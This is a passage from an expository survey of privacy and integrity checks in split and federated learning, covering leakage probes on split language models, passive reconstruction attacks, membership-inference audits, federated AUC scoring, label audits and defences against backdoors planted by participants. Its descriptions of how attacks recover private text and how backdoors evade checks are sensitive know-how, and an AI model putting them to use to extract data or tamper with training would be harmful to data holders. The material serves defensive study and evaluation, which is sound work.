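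To repair this, the trusted node scaled down any gradient row longer than a fixed limit and added random noise to every row, so the decoys no longer had zero gradients. In three runs, the zeros disappeared from all 1,024 frames inspected per run, and every probe did no better than guessing. The repair raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, equivalent to a 1 per cent rise in perplexity. It was tested only on the four-layer version, and no experiment tested whether an attacker could overcome the noise by collecting gradients over many steps.

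### Calibrating the audit

Politis and Pappas started their audit by listing every channel, meaning everything the untrusted party could observe or exploit. They measured the activations, the gradients and the two combined, but not attacks that accumulate observations across training steps, the state that the cloud keeps, the timing of messages, the response side of the exchange, or attempts to infer who or what was in the training data. They had a suitable test for active tampering by the cloud but did not run it at the repaired system's scale. The original evaluation had no list of channels, so nobody noticed that its passing result did not cover the gradient.

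They then measured how large a leak had to be for the test to detect it, by planting readable traces of a known, gradually increasing share of the tokens in the messages. A system failed the test if the upper end of the confidence interval for the attacker's advantage exceeded 1 percentage point. The measured advantage was 0.35 points with traces of either 2 or 4 per cent of tokens, and 0.98 points at 6 per cent, where the upper end first exceeded the limit. A leak of 4 per cent of tokens could therefore have passed. Another measure, based on the probe's loss, hardly changed even when the traces covered 30 per cent of tokens. These figures come from a single calibration run.

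A probe may find nothing because it cannot read that kind of activation. As a positive control, the same type of probe was trained on the system with its defences off and on. With the defences off, the upper bound on the probe's accuracy was 28.54 per cent, which is 24.19 points above the 4.35 per cent expected from guessing. With the defences on, the excess was 0.29 points. The 24.19-point excess overstates the leak, because the probe's best training stage was chosen using the same data on which it was scored, but it does show that the probe could read undefended activations. On an older set of captured messages, the same type of probe scored only 0.66 points above guessing with the defences off, and 0.50 points above with shuffled labels, so a low score on those messages with the defences on would not have shown that the defences worked.

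The researchers fixed the limit and the scoring rules before the last three of the nine runs and before testing the repair, so they could not adjust them to suit those results. The first six runs were exploratory. The researchers also used shuffled labels as a negative control, which revealed at least one false alarm. In six runs, one measure had suggested that an attacker could tell which rows were in the training data, but the signal remained when they shuffled the labels. They traced it to the probe memorising its own training rows.

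They also examined three other recent evaluations of split language models and found that none combined planted leaks, shuffled labels and a limit set in advance. They picked those three deliberately, so the comparison cannot show how common the omission is. Their own case study covers one system and one small model, and the runs that passed the quality check lasted only 2,000 training steps. An internal rescoring matched the main results, but the raw predictions are not public, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the check.

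### How far a pass extends

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, re-examined this case and several others from their own research. They sort privacy results into five verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example from their research |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A calibrated attack exceeds the limit | The activations and gradients together exceeded it in all six runs |
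| Non-detection | A calibrated attack stays within the limit | The check on activations, for someone who sees only activations |
| Undetermined | A required test is missing or failed calibration | Six of 19 designs in a later search |
| Invalid | An error means the score measures something else | A test that compared each token's activations with the next token |
| Out of scope | Someone applies a result to a party that sees more | The check on activations, applied to the cloud |

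A small programming error can make a system look private. The invalid test was meant to measure whether an attacker could reconstruct a token from that token's activations, but the code was off by one position. It instead measured how well the activations predicted the next token, so its scores were not evidence about reconstruction.

The search through 19 designs was meant to use 24 probes covering different messages, targets and types of defence, but only four passed calibration, and all four read gradients. Those four still found leaks in 13 designs. The other six designs failed because they damaged the model or gained too little from the cloud's layers, and their privacy remained undetermined. Repairing the other 20 probes could have exposed more leaks but could not have cleared any of the 13, so an incomplete set of tests can be enough to reject a design but not to approve one.

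If an eavesdropper's attack succeeds, a cloud that sees everything the eavesdropper sees can run the same attack with the same success. But a failed attack doesn't rule out a breach by the cloud, which might succeed by using the extra information it has. In one of the experiments, someone who intercepted rotated activations without the key recovered 3.71 per cent of tokens, and 5.73 per cent in the worst session. This result gave no assurance about a compromised cloud, which had the key in memory and could undo the rotation.

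Some evaluators instead estimate the mutual information between the data and the messages, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The estimator that Politis and Pappas examined gives a lower bound on this quantity, so a result near zero does not rule out a complete leak. For example, a message that copies one of 256 equally likely symbols reveals 8 bits, but the estimator can return zero if its scoring function gives every pair of symbol and message the same score.

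The unit of scoring can also change the conclusion. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, attacked an undefended GPT-2 split after the sixth of its 12 layers. The attacker had the public weights of the first six layers and 32 public documents, but none of the private text. It recovered 94.20 per cent of the private tokens from activations alone and 97.38 per cent when gradients were added. The share of 32-token documents recovered without error rose much more, from 13.71 to 37.77 per cent, because small gains per token compound over a document. If errors were independent, the two token rates would give error-free recovery of 0.942³² ≈ 15 per cent and 0.9738³² ≈ 43 per cent of documents.

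One defence in that experiment blended each activation with a decoy. It cut exact copies to at most 1.48 per cent of documents, but the attacker still recovered 83 to 91 per cent of tokens. An evaluator who counted only exact copies would have judged the defence a success. It also raised perplexity by 27 to 32 per cent.

### What a passive server can recover

A system may also pass a privacy test because the attacks available at the time were weak. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested a server that follows the training protocol and only analyses what it receives. Their attack, SDAR, requires labelled examples similar to the client's, but none of the client's own. In the main experiments, the server began with as many examples as the client.

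They tested it on small photographs, using standard 20-layer image networks. In the deepest of their main settings, the client ran 15 of the layers, which should have made its photographs hard to recover. On CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, the server reconstructed them with a mean squared error of 0.021, or a typical error of about 0.15 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. In a U-shaped split, the server also inferred about 98 per cent of the hidden labels correctly and reconstructed the photographs with an error below 0.025.

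An earlier passive attack, PCAT, had an error of 0.057 in the ordinary split, and its label guesses in the U-shaped split were no better than chance. An evaluator who tried only PCAT could have concluded that the U-shaped split kept the labels private.

SDAR still worked when the server knew less. When the server had only 5 per cent as many examples as the client, SDAR's error in the ordinary split rose from 0.021 to 0.030. When the server did not know the design of the client's layers, the error rose to 0.026. Of the several defences Zhu and colleagues tried, the most effective was training the client's layers to produce activations less statistically related to the photographs. At its strongest, on a collection with 100 classes, this defence raised the attacker's error from 0.022 to 0.043 but cut the model's training accuracy from 96 to 75 per cent. They argued that differential privacy,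 which adds enough noise to limit mathematically what a message reveals about any person, would make the activations useless, but did not test it.

The results show that labels and inputs can leak even when the data holder keeps the labels and the last layers. They don't give a leakage rate for hospitals, because the experiments used ordinary photographs and assumed the server could collect similar ones. Every class in the server's examples also had to appear in the client's data.

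### Auditing membership in federated learning

In federated learning each participant has the whole model, so a participant such as a hospital can run some privacy tests itself. Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, designed an audit that measures how well an attacker can tell whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Membership alone can be sensitive, because if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

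The audit works because a model's confidence in the correct answer tends to rise faster for records it trains on. After each round, the hospital notes the model's confidence for each record, then fits a straight line through each record's values. Confidence values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over three rounds give a slope of 0.3 per round, while 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a slope of 0.1. The hospital classifies records with slopes above a threshold as members of the training set. To set the threshold, it needs records that it kept out of training. Because it knows which records it used, it can count the correct identifications and the false alarms. An outside auditor would need the hospital to run the audit or share its list of training records.

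The hospital can run the test on the combined model, which every participant sees, and on its own updates, which the server sees unless secure aggregation hides them. Chang and colleagues recommend taking the higher of the two results when the server is the suspected attacker. In their experiments, the audit took about 1.2 seconds of GPU time per round, about half the 2.3 seconds that training took. They still call this overhead negligible because participants routinely compute the same kind of figures to monitor training. Audits based on the gradient of each record took about 860 seconds.

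The share of training records that the audit identified varied widely between datasets. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it identified 54.4 per cent on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and 12.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 model was badly overfitted, with perfect accuracy on its training data and 34 per cent on new photographs, which makes its training records easier to recognise. Tests of the combined model on medical data allowed 2 per cent false alarms, so guessing would identify 2 per cent of training records. The version of the audit that used confidence identified 34.1 per cent on hospital discharge records, 19.0 per cent on photographs of skin disease, 6.4 per cent on retinal scans, 2.4 per cent on kidney scans and 1.9 per cent on a simple collection of medical images.

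The results near 2 per cent might mean that those models leak little about membership, but a stronger attack could still find more. Chang and colleagues built a version of the audit that uses more compute, training 16 additional models for comparison and taking about 94 seconds per round. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, it identified 32.4 per cent of training records, compared with 12.8 per cent for the low-compute audit. The models and data were the same, so the low-compute audit had underestimated the risk, and a hospital should treat its result as a minimum.

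*United We Defend* (2026), a later paper on defences against membership inference, includes the audit among seven attacks that track a model over many rounds. Another of the seven, FedMIA, uses other participants' updates to estimate how a model behaves on a record it did not train on. A server that sees individual updates can run FedMIA, but a hospital without the others' updates cannot use it to check how exposed its own patients are.

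## Experiments in scoring models and checking labels where the data stays

A hospital can run the membership audit because it has both the model and the patient records. It can measure accuracy the same way and send the developer only the result. In federated evaluation, the developer sends the model to the data holders, each runs it on its own labelled examples, and a server combines the statistics they return. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that the server often has no realistic test set of its own. *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to Google, whose researchers used it to check a trained model's accuracy on data stored on users' devices.

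A data holder with only some of the layers, as in a U-shaped split, needs the other parties to run theirs during the test.

### A worked example with three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals test the retina model on 50 patients in total. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1. Each hospital divides its patients' scores into four bins, counts the diseased and healthy patients in each bin, and sends the server only these eight counts.

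| Score | Hospital A (diseased / healthy) | Hospital B | Hospital C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 / 5 | 1 / 4 | 0 / 3 | 1 / 12 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 6 / 6 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 5 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 10 / 2 |

If the model classifies every patient with a score above 0.5 as diseased, it is correct for 6 + 10 = 16 diseased patients and 12 + 10 = 22 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 38 out of 50, or 76 per cent.

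That figure depends on the threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of diseased patients the model flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An exact calculation would compare every diseased patient with every healthy one, including pairs from different hospitals. Cormode and Markov (2022), in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, avoid this by using the bins. If bin *i* contains *p*ᵢ diseased and *n*ᵢ healthy patients, out of *P* and *N* in total, their estimate is

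AUC ≈ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ (*n*₁ + … + *n*ᵢ₋₁ + ½*n*ᵢ) / (*PN*).

Each diseased patient counts as ranked above all the healthy patients in lower bins and half of those in the same bin. For the three hospitals, the sum is 1 × 6 + 3 × 17 + 6 × 25 + 10 × 29 = 497. There are 20 × 30 = 600 pairs, so the estimate is 0.83.

The bins do not show the order of the scores within them. In 98 of the 600 pairs, both patients are in the same bin, so the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.91. With only two bins, divided at 0.5, the estimate would be 0.77 and the range 0.59 to 0.95. Cormode and Markov prove that with *B* equally full bins the error is at most 1/(2*B*), so 50 bins keep it within 0.01. If the scores are spread smoothly, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*B*². The server finds boundaries that fill the bins equally by first collecting counts on a fine grid. In Cormode and Markov's tests,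 equally full bins reduced the error by up to a factor of ten compared with bins of equal width.

### What noise does to the score

Small counts can identify people. Anyone who sees Hospital B's column learns that the model gave one of its diseased patients a very low score. Secure aggregation would hide the column from the server, but a participant who knows the other columns could still recover it by subtracting the others from the totals. Adding random noise to the counts limits what even this participant can learn.

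If noise adds 3 to the count of healthy patients in the top bin, the estimated AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.78 and the accuracy from 76 to 72 per cent. If each hospital had 100 times as many patients, distributed in the same way, the same noise would change the AUC by less than 0.001.

Cormode and Markov tested three levels of protection on three synthetic datasets from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Each dataset had between 600,000 and 1 million rows. They ran the test on one computer and simulated many clients, each with one labelled example.

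| Protection | What the server receives | Typical AUC error |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | Exact totals | 0.00001 with 100 bins |
| Secure aggregation, with a little noise from each client | Noisy totals | 0.001 |
| Enough noise from each client to protect it without secure aggregation | Noisy individual reports | 0.005 |

With noise, using more than about 20 to 40 bins made little difference. The last row also used a weaker privacy setting than the one above it, so the gap would be wider at the same setting. With an error of 0.005, a developer would find it hard to choose between two similar models but could still notice a deployed model getting worse. Good results needed more than 10,000 clients with the shared noise and more than 100,000 when each client protected its own data. A few hospitals with several hundred test patients between them would fall far short of these numbers.

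The developer can also use these counts to calibrate the model, which means adjusting its scores to match how often patients have the disease. In the top bin, 10 of 12 patients are diseased, so the developer could replace scores in that bin with 0.83. On two of the Kaggle datasets, the original scores were off by about 0.1 and 0.08 on average. Federated calibration reduced this to about 0.01 with exact totals or shared noise, and to about 0.02 with the heavier noise used when each client protected itself. On the third dataset, where the original scores were already good, calibrating with the heavier noise made them worse.

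*Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025), which cites Cormode and Markov, covers the whole ROC curve and the precision-recall curve, not just the AUC. A developer choosing a threshold needs these curves, because models with the same AUC can make different mistakes at the threshold a clinic uses.

### Scoring under encryption

Methods that add noise have trouble with small test sets, which are common in medicine. In *FHAUC*, Baykara, Ünal and Akgün (2024) tested one such method, DPAUC, on advertising data divided among 15 parties. With 458,407 examples, 25 thresholds and the strictest privacy setting, DPAUC gave an average AUC of 0.744, close to the true 0.745. With 100 examples and 100 thresholds, it gave an average of 192, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. They did not test Cormode and Markov's method, which chooses its bins differently.

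Their alternative adds no noise. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The data holders share a secret key that the server does not have. At each of several agreed thresholds, every holder counts its true positives (diseased patients the model flags) and false positives (healthy patients it flags), and sends the server encrypted sums and differences of these counts. The server combines them to calculate

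AUC ≈ Σᵢ (TPᵢ + TPᵢ₋₁)(FPᵢ − FPᵢ₋₁) / (2 × *P* × *N*),

where TPᵢ and FPᵢ are the totals at threshold *i*. For the three hospitals, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 gives true positives of 0, 10, 16, 19 and 20, and false positives of 0, 2, 8, 18 and 30. The top line of the formula is 994 and the bottom line is 1,200, which again gives 0.83.

Division is difficult under this kind of encryption, so the hospitals do it after decrypting. The server first disguises the two numbers to keep the totals private. Suppose it picks *c* = 3 and *d* = 2. It sends back encrypted versions of 994 × 2 + 1,200 × 3 = 5,588 and 1,200 × 2 = 2,400, along with the ratio *c*/*d* = 1.5. The hospitals decrypt the disguised numbers and calculate 5,588/2,400 − 1.5 = 0.83. They learn the AUC but not how many diseased and healthy patients the others have.

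For 100 parties, the server's calculation took 0.68 seconds on one processor core, and the result was 99.93 per cent accurate. On the test set of 100 examples, the estimates ranged from 0.761 to 0.765, and the true value was 0.765. Baykara and colleagues contrast this with an exact method that uses secure multi-party computation, in which the parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. That method took about 1,400 seconds for 8,000 examples from eight parties.

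A stronger version also detects a server that miscalculates. The holders submit the same counts twice under different random disguises, and if the server departs from the procedure, the two resulting AUCs differ. This nearly doubles the computing time. Both versions assume that the holders enter their true counts and that none of them helps the server, because any holder could decrypt the others' counts with the shared key.

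### Judging free-text answers

Counting correct answers works when each example has one correct label, but a summary or a piece of advice can be good in many ways. Developers often ask a large commercial model to judge such answers, but here that would mean sending private material to another company. *FedEval-LLM* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2024) instead used the participants' own models as judges.

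The researchers simulated eight participants, each of which fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open language model, on its own data. The participants shared a list of questions without answers. For each question, two participants' models wrote answers and five other participants' models chose the better one. Every judge saw the pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded its verdict if that changed with the order. They kept the comparisons on which the judges mostly agreed and used them to train each participant's model further as a judge. They then scored the jointly trained model by having several of these judges compare its answers with a reference model's and taking a majority vote.

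The researchers checked the judges against human choices on two tasks, following instructions and summarising online posts. They counted a verdict as usable if it did not depend on the order of the answers.

| Judge | Instructions: usable verdicts | Instructions: usable verdicts that matched people's | Summaries: usable verdicts | Summaries: usable verdicts that matched people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
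| Original LLaMA-7B | 14% | 43% | 2.5% | 56% |
| PandaLM, a model trained on 300,000 judgments of instruction-following | 72% | 71% | 47% | 52% |
| One participant's judge, on average | 63% | 71% | 48% | 62% |
| Five participants' judges voting | 89% | 65% | 85% | 58% |

Voting produced many more usable verdicts but made each one slightly less reliable. On summaries, 58 per cent is only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. The judges may still be good enough to track a model's progress, because errors partly average out over many questions. During joint training on the summary task, their scores closely followed ROUGE-L, a standard measure of how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. PandaLM consistently rated the untrained model's summaries higher because they were longer. Familiarity with the participants' own task mattered more here than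 PandaLM's much larger set of training judgments.

He and colleagues argue that the method protects privacy because it needs neither an outside service nor a shared set of labelled answers. But the participants exchange their models' answers, which can repeat passages from the training data. If the scores decide how much credit each participant receives, the judges' own organisations also have a stake in the outcome.

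### Finding wrong labels after the model has memorised them

Accuracy and AUC are only as good as the recorded labels. Training makes wrong labels harder to find, because a model trained for long enough memorises them and then gives the wrong answer confidently. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, preliminary version, November 2026) proposes a test called the label-swap audit, which still works after the model has memorised the wrong labels.

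For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the gradient contains the factor *p* − *y*, the predicted probability minus the label. Suppose a clerk records a healthy patient as diseased, so *y* = 1. Early in training the model might give *p* = 0.3, so the factor is −0.7 and the gradient is large. Once the model has memorised the error, *p* might be 0.999 and the factor −0.001. A correctly labelled diseased patient would have a similar value, so neither the loss nor the size of the gradient would then distinguish the two patients.

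The label-swap audit ignores the gradient's length and uses its pattern. For an example with label *y*, let *g*(*y*) be the gradient of the loss with respect to selected weights in the network's last four blocks. The audit takes the size of each entry and divides by the total, which gives the gradient allocation

*q*(*y*) = |*g*(*y*)| / Σ|*g*(*y*)|.

The gradients (−3, 1, 0, 0) and (−0.003, 0.001, 0, 0) both give the allocation (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), although the second is a thousand times smaller. The allocation shows which weights the example would change most, regardless of how large the change would be.

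The data holder then averages the allocations of all the examples with the same recorded label. This gives a class mean *μ*꜀ for each class *c*. To measure how well an example fits a label, the audit uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists with the same proportions and 0 for two allocations with no weights in common. The margin is

*m*(*y*) = cos(*q*(*y*), *μ*_y) − the highest cos(*q*(*y*), *μ*꜀) for any other class *c*.

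The calculation leaves the example out of its own class mean. The audit next finds the other class *a* that the example most resembles, recalculates the gradient as if *a* were the label, and flags the example if *m*(*a*) > *m*(*y*).

Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". Its allocation has a similarity of 0.60 to the dog mean and 0.70 to the cat mean, so its margin is −0.10. With the label "cat", its allocation has a similarity of 0.90 to the cat mean and 0.65 to the dog mean, so the margin rises to 0.25. The audit flags the photograph and proposes the label "cat". The rule needs no threshold because it compares the two margins for the same photograph.

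Li, Fan and colleagues explain the method in terms of the two parts of a layer's gradient, the activations entering the layer and the error signal coming back. The activations depend mainly on the photograph, while the pattern of the error signal depends on the label. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" therefore combines a cat's activations with a dog's error pattern and fits neither class well. Changing the label to "cat" makes the two parts match.

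### What the data holder sends, and how well the audit works

The data holder runs the model and calculates the allocations on its own machine. For *K* classes, it sends the auditor 2*K* + 4 numbers per example:

- *K* products comparing the allocation under the recorded label with each class total
- *K* products for the allocation under the alternative label
- the squared lengths of the two allocations
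- the recorded label and the alternative label

With ten classes, this makes 24 numbers. The holder also sends, once for the whole dataset, the length and the number of examples for each class total. The auditor can then reproduce every flag without receiving the photographs or the gradients.

In the main experiments, Li, Fan and colleagues trained two image networks on CIFAR-10N, the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators. In its noisiest version, about 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. After 40 passes through the data, the networks had memorised at least 99 per cent of the wrong labels. Comparing allocations still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Scores based on the loss or on the gradient's size reached only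 0.73 to 0.76.

The share of flagged examples is an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The figures below are for one of the two networks, a vision transformer.

| Labels | Truly wrong | Flagged after 2 passes | Flagged after 40 passes | Model disagrees with label after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, best human labels | 8.3% | 9.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ten classes, noisiest human labels | 39.4% | 38.8% | 28.9% | 0.6% |
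| Ten classes, random errors | 58.4% | 59.2% | 54.8% | 1.9% |
| 100 classes, human labels | 41.3% | 40.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |

After 40 passes with this network, the audit's estimates for the ten-class photographs were between 54 and 96 per cent of the true error rate. For the other network, the lowest figure was 43 per cent. Almost all the flagged labels were wrong, so the estimates are best read as minimums. The audit had most trouble with errors between similar classes. On the 100-class photographs, it found 28 per cent of wrong labels that named a related class, such as another kind of tree, and 54 per cent of the rest. Doctors are most likely to confuse similar diseases, so an audit of medical labels could miss many important errors.

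The results on text were much weaker. Across nine tests with three language models, the average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the other scores that needed only the finished model. Once the models had memorised the wrong labels, the audit usually flagged only 1 to 12 per cent of examples, although about 40 per cent were mislabelled.

For images, retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.6 percentage points on average and up to 47. Removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than 2 points. The label-swap audit took 14 to 27 seconds to check 5,000 photographs. Confident learning, an established method, took about 23 minutes because it trained four more models. The two methods separated right from wrong labels about equally well, but confident learning recovered 93 per cent of the true error rate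 on average, against 74 per cent for the label-swap audit. A data holder able to do the extra training would get a better estimate of the error rate from confident learning.

To test privacy, the researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from the numbers sent. They gave the attacker the model, the class totals, and labelled photographs from the same collection. The reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the average picture of the class. The true photograph was the closest match among 1,000 candidates for 0.67 per cent of examples. The rate would be 0.1 per cent by chance, and it was 3 per cent when the decoder received the network's final activations. So a little information about individual photographs leaks, and there is no formal limit on how much a better attack could extract.

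The test covered only the photographs, but the message also contains every recorded label. A hospital that chose a U-shaped split to keep its diagnoses private could not send that message unchanged. The audit also needs gradients from several blocks of the network, which suits federated learning. In a split model, the cloud firm may hold those blocks and would then have to take part in the audit.

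The audit can miss consistent errors entirely because it compares labels only with one another. Suppose a hospital had reversed every diagnosis and trained a model on its own. The class labeled "healthy" would contain only diseased patients, who would all fit it well, so the audit would flag no more examples than if every label were correct.

### Synthetic examples for debugging

An audit of labels cannot show what has gone wrong with the inputs. Developers usually find such faults by looking at examples, which they cannot do when the data stay with their holders. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019) tests a substitute. The data holders jointly train a generative model, with noise added to protect individuals, and the developer inspects the new examples it produces, which resemble the training data.

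In one experiment, the researchers introduced a bug into text about programming and listed words the generator produced. Without the bug, the most common entries were technical terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". When the bug affected all the data, the list filled with pairs such as "i have", "i am" and "this is", each listed as a single word. From these pairs, a developer could guess, without reading any user's text, that the software was joining words it should have kept apart.

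The method was less sensitive to rare faults. When the bug affected 10 per cent of the data, "i have" and "i am" were already the top two entries. At 1 per cent, the 20 most common entries included no joined pairs, and the list looked almost the same as without the bug. A fault confined to one small hospital in a large network could also remain hidden.

Generating synthetic data for inspection is now common enough that a practical guide, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), covers it. To check whether synthetic examples resemble real ones that nobody can collect, the guide recommends training a model on the synthetic data and sending it to the data holders, who test it on their real data. The developer can also compare the two sets of data statistically, but this adds work because either the holders must do part of the calculation or the server must first collect protected statistics from them.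 These tests can show that the synthetic data are useful overall, but they would not reveal a rare fault that the generator failed to reproduce.

### When a data holder reports false numbers

In all these methods, the data holders calculate the statistics, and they could report false ones. Suppose Hospital C wants the retina model to look better, so it reports all six of its diseased patients in the top bin and all eight healthy ones in the bottom bin. The total numbers of diseased and healthy patients don't change, but the AUC rises from 0.83 to 0.90 and the accuracy from 76 to 82 per cent. Under secure aggregation, the server could not detect that one hospital had reported a perfect result.

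Encryption does not protect against false counts, because the server in Baykara and colleagues' system would process them as correctly as true ones. A vote among judges limits the influence of one dishonest participant, but not of a majority. In the label-swap audit, a data holder could leave out its worst records or invent the 24 numbers. Li, Fan and colleagues list formal privacy guarantees and audits of several data holders at once as their next steps, but not a check on the numbers.

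Some partial remedies let another party do the testing. Soltani and colleagues describe FOCUS, which estimates the quality of each participant's labels from two tests. The participant tests the joint model on its own data, and the server tests the participant's model on a benchmark set. If Hospital C had trained on carelessly labeled data, its model should do badly on the benchmark. But if it trained honestly and only exaggerated its test results, its model would do well and the false report could go undetected. A hospital with unusual patients might also be wrongly judged careless.

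In Refiner, another system in the survey, randomly chosen validators test each participant's model on data supplied by whoever commissioned the training, so no participant scores its own model. Both systems need test data that can leave its owner, which the parties often lack. A cryptographic proof could instead show that a reported score was computed from a fixed set of records, but it would not show that a doctor had recorded the right diagnosis in them.

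## Experiments in checking the work of other participants during training

A hospital that can report false test scores can also send a faulty contribution while the model is still learning. The fault may be accidental, such as a broken processor, or deliberate. Some tampering stops the model from improving, which the developer soon notices. A backdoor is harder to notice because it makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer only when the input has a certain feature, and leaves its other answers unchanged. The developer cannot inspect the machines that computed the contributions, so it has to judge by what they send.

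### Robust aggregation needs the updates that secure aggregation hides

In federated learning, the usual defence is robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the influence of outliers. Suppose four hospitals propose to change one weight by 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 30. The average is 8.3, almost entirely because of the last update. Taking the median instead gives 1.1. Another rule, Krum, adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. Neither rule can be applied under secure aggregation, because the server has access only to the sum, 33.1.

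The hospitals could compute the median jointly through secure multi-party computation. But in *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) consider such methods too demanding for federated learning, which may involve hundreds of thousands of devices. A developer who wants to keep secure aggregation therefore needs a check that works on the combined model or on hidden updates.

### Participants vote on the combined model

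In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), participants check the combined model after each round. The server sends the new model to ten randomly chosen participants, along with the models it accepted in recent rounds. Each participant runs all these models on its own labelled examples and calculates each model's error rate for every class. Honest training changes these rates only slightly from round to round, while a new backdoor tends to disturb the rates for one or a few classes, even on examples that lack the backdoor's feature. A participant votes to reject the new model if the latest change looks unusual compared with earlier ones. If enough participants vote to reject it, the server discards the round.

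Some voters may lie. If up to *m* of *n* voters are malicious, the number of objections required, *q*, must satisfy

*m* < *q* ≤ *n* − *m*.

With ten voters, three of whom lie, the number of votes needed to reject a model, *q*, must be between four and seven. The liars then cannot reject a good model by themselves, and the seven honest voters can reject a bad one if enough of them notice the problem. The workable range is narrower because honest voters with unusual data sometimes misjudge a model.

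Andreina and colleagues simulated training with 100 participants on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, and with 3,550 participants on handwritten digits. None of the voters had examples with the backdoor's feature. With five objections required to reject a model and a look-back setting of 20 rounds, the voters caught every tampered model on both datasets. They wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean rounds on the photographs and none on the digits. A server testing alone on its own small dataset also caught every tampered model, but wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent of clean rounds on the photographs. When the attacker tuned its updates to pass the same test on the attacker's own data, the voters missed at most 11 per cent of tampered models.

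The perfect detection was measured on at most 15 tampered updates per setting, and it depended on the look-back. With a look-back of 10, the voters missed every tampered model on the digits. With a look-back of 30, they missed 20 to 60 per cent of them on the photographs. False alarms can also outnumber correct rejections when tampering is rare. If 10 rounds in 1,000 contain tampering, a false-alarm rate of 2.9 per cent would also reject about 29 clean rounds, so roughly three of every four rejections would be mistakes. Each mistaken rejection wastes the honest participants' work for that round, and a correct rejection does not identify who tampered.

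Each voter also needs the new model and 21 earlier ones. For a network with 11 million weights, stored at four bytes each, the voter has to receive nearly a gigabyte of data unless it has kept copies.

### Proofs that a hidden update is small

Lycklama and colleagues check the hidden updates instead. A participant can outweigh the others in a single round only by sending an unusually large update, so the server limits each update's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the update (4, −1) has a length of about 4.1.

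The server can enforce the limit without seeing the update by asking each participant for commitments, short values that prevent the participant from changing the hidden numbers later. The participant also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed numbers are within the limit and reveals nothing else about them. The commitments can be added together like the numbers they hide, so they are compatible with how secure aggregation computes its total.

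In every round of the experiments, an attacker controlled one of the 30 or 40 participants. Without a limit, the attacker's backdoor worked on more than 95 per cent of the targeted digits and more than 80 per cent of the targeted photographs. When the backdoor targeted a common kind of input, a suitable limit prevented it with hardly any loss of accuracy.

Limits worked much less well for rare inputs. A useful model has to learn rare cases from the few participants who have them, so an update that teaches something false about a rare disease may be no larger than an honest one. A hospital network would find this weakness hard to accept, since rare diseases are one reason for hospitals to train a model together.

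The proofs are compact because their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of values they cover. Participants must still compute them and the server must verify them in every round, so the design includes ways to reduce the number of checks. Dividing the server's role among several non-colluding organisations would be more efficient, but Lycklama and colleagues think that kind of trust is hard to arrange.

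Later work has added many defences without settling the conflict with secure aggregation. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) uses groups of neighbouring participants to detect backdoors in decentralised learning. It cites BaFFLe and at least ten other defences. Several of these inspect individual gradients or models, which secure aggregation would hide.

### Split learning: clients that start from different models

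In split learning, the server can watch its own layers change as each hospital trains, but the changes are hard to compare because the hospitals take turns. Suppose hospital A moves one of the server's weights from 0 to 1.0, and hospital B, starting from there, moves it to 1.2. B's change is smaller, but B might have made the same change as A from the same starting point. A difference between hospitals that would suggest tampering in federated learning may here reflect only the order in which they trained. Tampering by one hospital also affects the later ones, because they continue training the altered model.

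Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues presented *SafeSplit* at the 2025 NDSS security conference. They call it the first defence against backdoors that clients plant in split learning. They use a U-shaped split, so the server can analyse only the middle layers. The server stores these layers after each client's turn and compares the latest *N* versions, where *N* is the number of clients.

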